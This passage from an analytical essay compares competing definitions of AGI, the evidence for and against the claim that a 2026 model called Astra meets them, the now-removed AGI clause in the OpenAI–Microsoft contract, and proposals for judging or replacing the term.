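However, we do not expect most people to score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is more than having a college degree. Burnell and colleagues' proposal has the same problem. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, but few people are above the median in everything. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the real share must be larger,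 but it is still well below half. Chen's group is right that a standard of this kind would exclude many generally intelligent people. That argument is a much weaker defence of a system that scores zero in an ability nearly everyone has.

The table sets out what each definition requires and what is known. Its last column states what nobody has measured.

| Definition | What a system must do | Evidence so far | Missing evidence |
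|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Work highly autonomously and outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of business workflows | A direct comparison with workers across most occupations |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | Astra did so on nearly all levels of a set of small games, with one of two harnesses | Tests of most other human skills |
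| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten abilities | Not met by GPT-5, at 57% | Published scores for any 2026 model |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Systems of about 2024 rated only "Emerging" | A rating of Astra or its rivals |
| Chen and co-authors | Do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | Met, in their judgement | An agreed list of the tasks that count |

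In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2025 they had called a score of 100% unlikely within a year, which was probably right, but nobody can confirm it without new scores. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that existing benchmarks couldn't reliably assess the faculties on their list, with especially large gaps for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They illustrated their method with three imaginary systems. Critics who say that Astra has failed to reach DeepMind's standard and enthusiasts who say that it has passed are therefore both claiming more than anyone has measured.

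DeepMind's levels are also limited because they treat every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this division and proposed five levels of generality instead. With only two categories, a system that gains many new abilities may seem to have made no progress until it suddenly becomes "general".

ARC Prize's definition covers far more than its games do. After Astra's success, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said the foundation had made clear at the start that saturating the benchmark "would not represent 'proof of achieving AGI.'" The foundation also pointed out that closed games with fixed rules lack the complexity of the real world. That is a good reason to want other evidence, but the games had the same limitation when the foundation used machines' failures at them to show that AGI hadn't arrived.

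Some of the most relevant evidence on whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition comes from OpenAI itself. According to Live Science, the company reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that take several steps and use several programs. The independent firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score at launch as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ranked lower than Sol had on the firm's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. These results don't compare Astra with human workers across the economy, and they don't support the claim that it outperforms them at most valuable work.

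Before Astra's release, Todd concluded that AI systems met none of the main definitions of AGI. He listed tasks at which they were worse than nearly all humans, such as managing a contractor decorating a bathroom or running a vending machine while someone tries to swindle the operator. Anyone who repeats the list now has to check that Astra and its rivals still fail at these tasks. People sometimes answered Todd that the models already had the intelligence and lacked only the right surrounding software. He replied that some of the gaps looked like missing skills, and that if the software is essential and nobody has built it, we don't yet have AGI.

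Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit the awkward result that the same model might then count as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a condition that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 the companies announced that Microsoft would help sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, which is difficult to measure well enough to decide who owns a licence.

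In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the procedure had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence until 2032, where previously its licence had been exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

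It is hard to say whether the profit test made the criterion easier or harder to meet. A narrow product could pass it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent. But a system as capable as any human could fail the test if competitors offered similar systems and drove prices down. The test measured profit instead of ability, and it suited the investors, who could keep their rights until the company could pay them in full.

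The panel was an improvement, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. Removing the clause made the question of whether AGI had arrived less important to both companies. As far as the published terms show, nothing in the contract depended on Brockman's remark in September. He may have had other commercial reasons for making it, but freeing OpenAI from Microsoft's licence wasn't one of them.

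### Passing the tests without doing the work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has defended some moving of goalposts. He argues that AI systems have passed tests people once thought sufficient for AGI, yet they don't do most of the work people expected such systems to do. It is then reasonable to conclude that the tests left something out.

Suppose an office manager believed in 2020 that a machine could replace most of her staff if it could converse about any subject, solve hard problems and write programs. Such a machine arrives, and she finds that she still needs nearly all of them. She has learned that office work requires more than those abilities. Perhaps much of it consists of remembering what a client said in March, noticing that a request makes no sense and asking the right colleague. If she adds these abilities to her criterion, she is correcting it, because the prediction she based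 on the old one failed.

Critics can use this defence only if they expected AGI to do office work. If machines later do that work, those critics have to count it in the machines' favour. The defence also holds only if the machines' limitations are why the work isn't getting done.

There are other possible reasons. Companies may need years to reorganise their work, check a system's security and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The law may require a human signature. Managers may not know what the systems can do, and customers may prefer a person. An employer might also decline to use a system that can do the job if it is too expensive. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol on its general tests.

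Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite economic evidence against the arrival of AGI, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Slow adoption could keep returns low even if the systems were excellent. They also rely on studies from 2023 to claim that machines can perform few occupational tasks reliably. This risks judging new systems by results from old ones, a habit Bowman criticised.

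A better test is to look at work where little delays adoption. A client who hires a freelancer online sees only the finished work, and needn't reorganise anything to accept it from a machine. A system that could replace a remote employee would also be easier to take on than a person, since a company could start a hundred copies on Monday and stop them on Friday. If machines still can't complete whole jobs under those conditions, slow adoption is a poor explanation. Benchmarks of workplace tasks also remove most of the obstacles to adoption. Astra completed only 41.4% of AutomationBench, and laws or reluctant managers can't explain its failures there, though faults in the test, like those in SWE-bench Verified, could explain some of them.

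Chen's group would say that all this concerns usefulness. According to Johnson, they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, and they think industry leaders have confused these with intelligence itself. Chen's group has a point, because no individual human could do most economically valuable work either. But under their definition, "AGI has arrived" doesn't imply that the economy is about to change. Todd worries instead that people who hear AGI is already here, and notice that life is much the same, may conclude that it was never a big deal and fail to prepare for systems that can do nearly everything a person can.

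### Whether to keep the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" is no longer useful. Todd reports that she has suggested "human level AI" instead, which at least makes the comparison with people explicit. She also expects AI to remain far better than people at some things and worse at others long after it has begun to transform society. If she is right, there may never be a clear point at which AI reaches the human level, and the most important changes could come well before it matches people at everything.

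More precise terms would settle some disputes. The AI Futures Project uses "Automated Coder" for a system that could replace the entire software engineering staff of an AGI project. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research and development without people, and from "Replacement AI", which would do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. It is much easier to show that someone is wrong about whether a machine has replaced a team of programmers than about whether it is AGI.

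But if everyone drops the term just when claims about AGI should be judged, nobody has to admit a mistake. Companies have raised money by promising AGI, and critics have built reputations by denying that it was near. Aguilera Briones observes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned the term's usefulness while the company keeps raising money for what the term describes. People who abandon the term should still say what they meant by it and whether that has happened.

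Aguilera Briones would keep the word and examine each definition before using it to reach a verdict. In addition to asking who controls a definition, he asks whether

- competent people could agree that a system had passed or failed;
- it requires breadth across fields chosen beforehand;
- it states whether the system must act on its own;
- it specifies the people or standard for comparison;
- it keeps the same meaning over time, with any changes applying only to later results.

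He graded each answer low, partial or high, and refused to add the grades together. He then tried the method on the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. He graded those definitions low on breadth, autonomy and the comparison group, mainly because the person making the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans. DeepMind's levels, the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's definition didn't support it. The economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence that machines were replacing labour.

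Aguilera Briones chose and graded the definitions by himself, and he says other people still need to test whether they would give the same grades, so his result shouldn't be treated as a vote of one to three. His evidence also comes from 2024 and 2025. For Chollet's definition, he cited a competition entry that solved 24% of the second set of ARC-AGI puzzles, a score that can't be used to judge Astra. His method is more useful than his verdict because it shows exactly what someone claiming general intelligence has left out. Brockman's remark, for example, specifies neither a test nor a comparison group. The Nature comment states that autonomy isn't required, but it also says that any exact threshold is arbitrary, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a system had passed.

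Aguilera Briones designed his questions for people who have to give a public yes or no, and he accepts that other purposes need other standards. An agency that wants early warning of dangerous systems can tolerate some false alarms, so it might reasonably use a looser definition than a court should use to decide who owns a licence.
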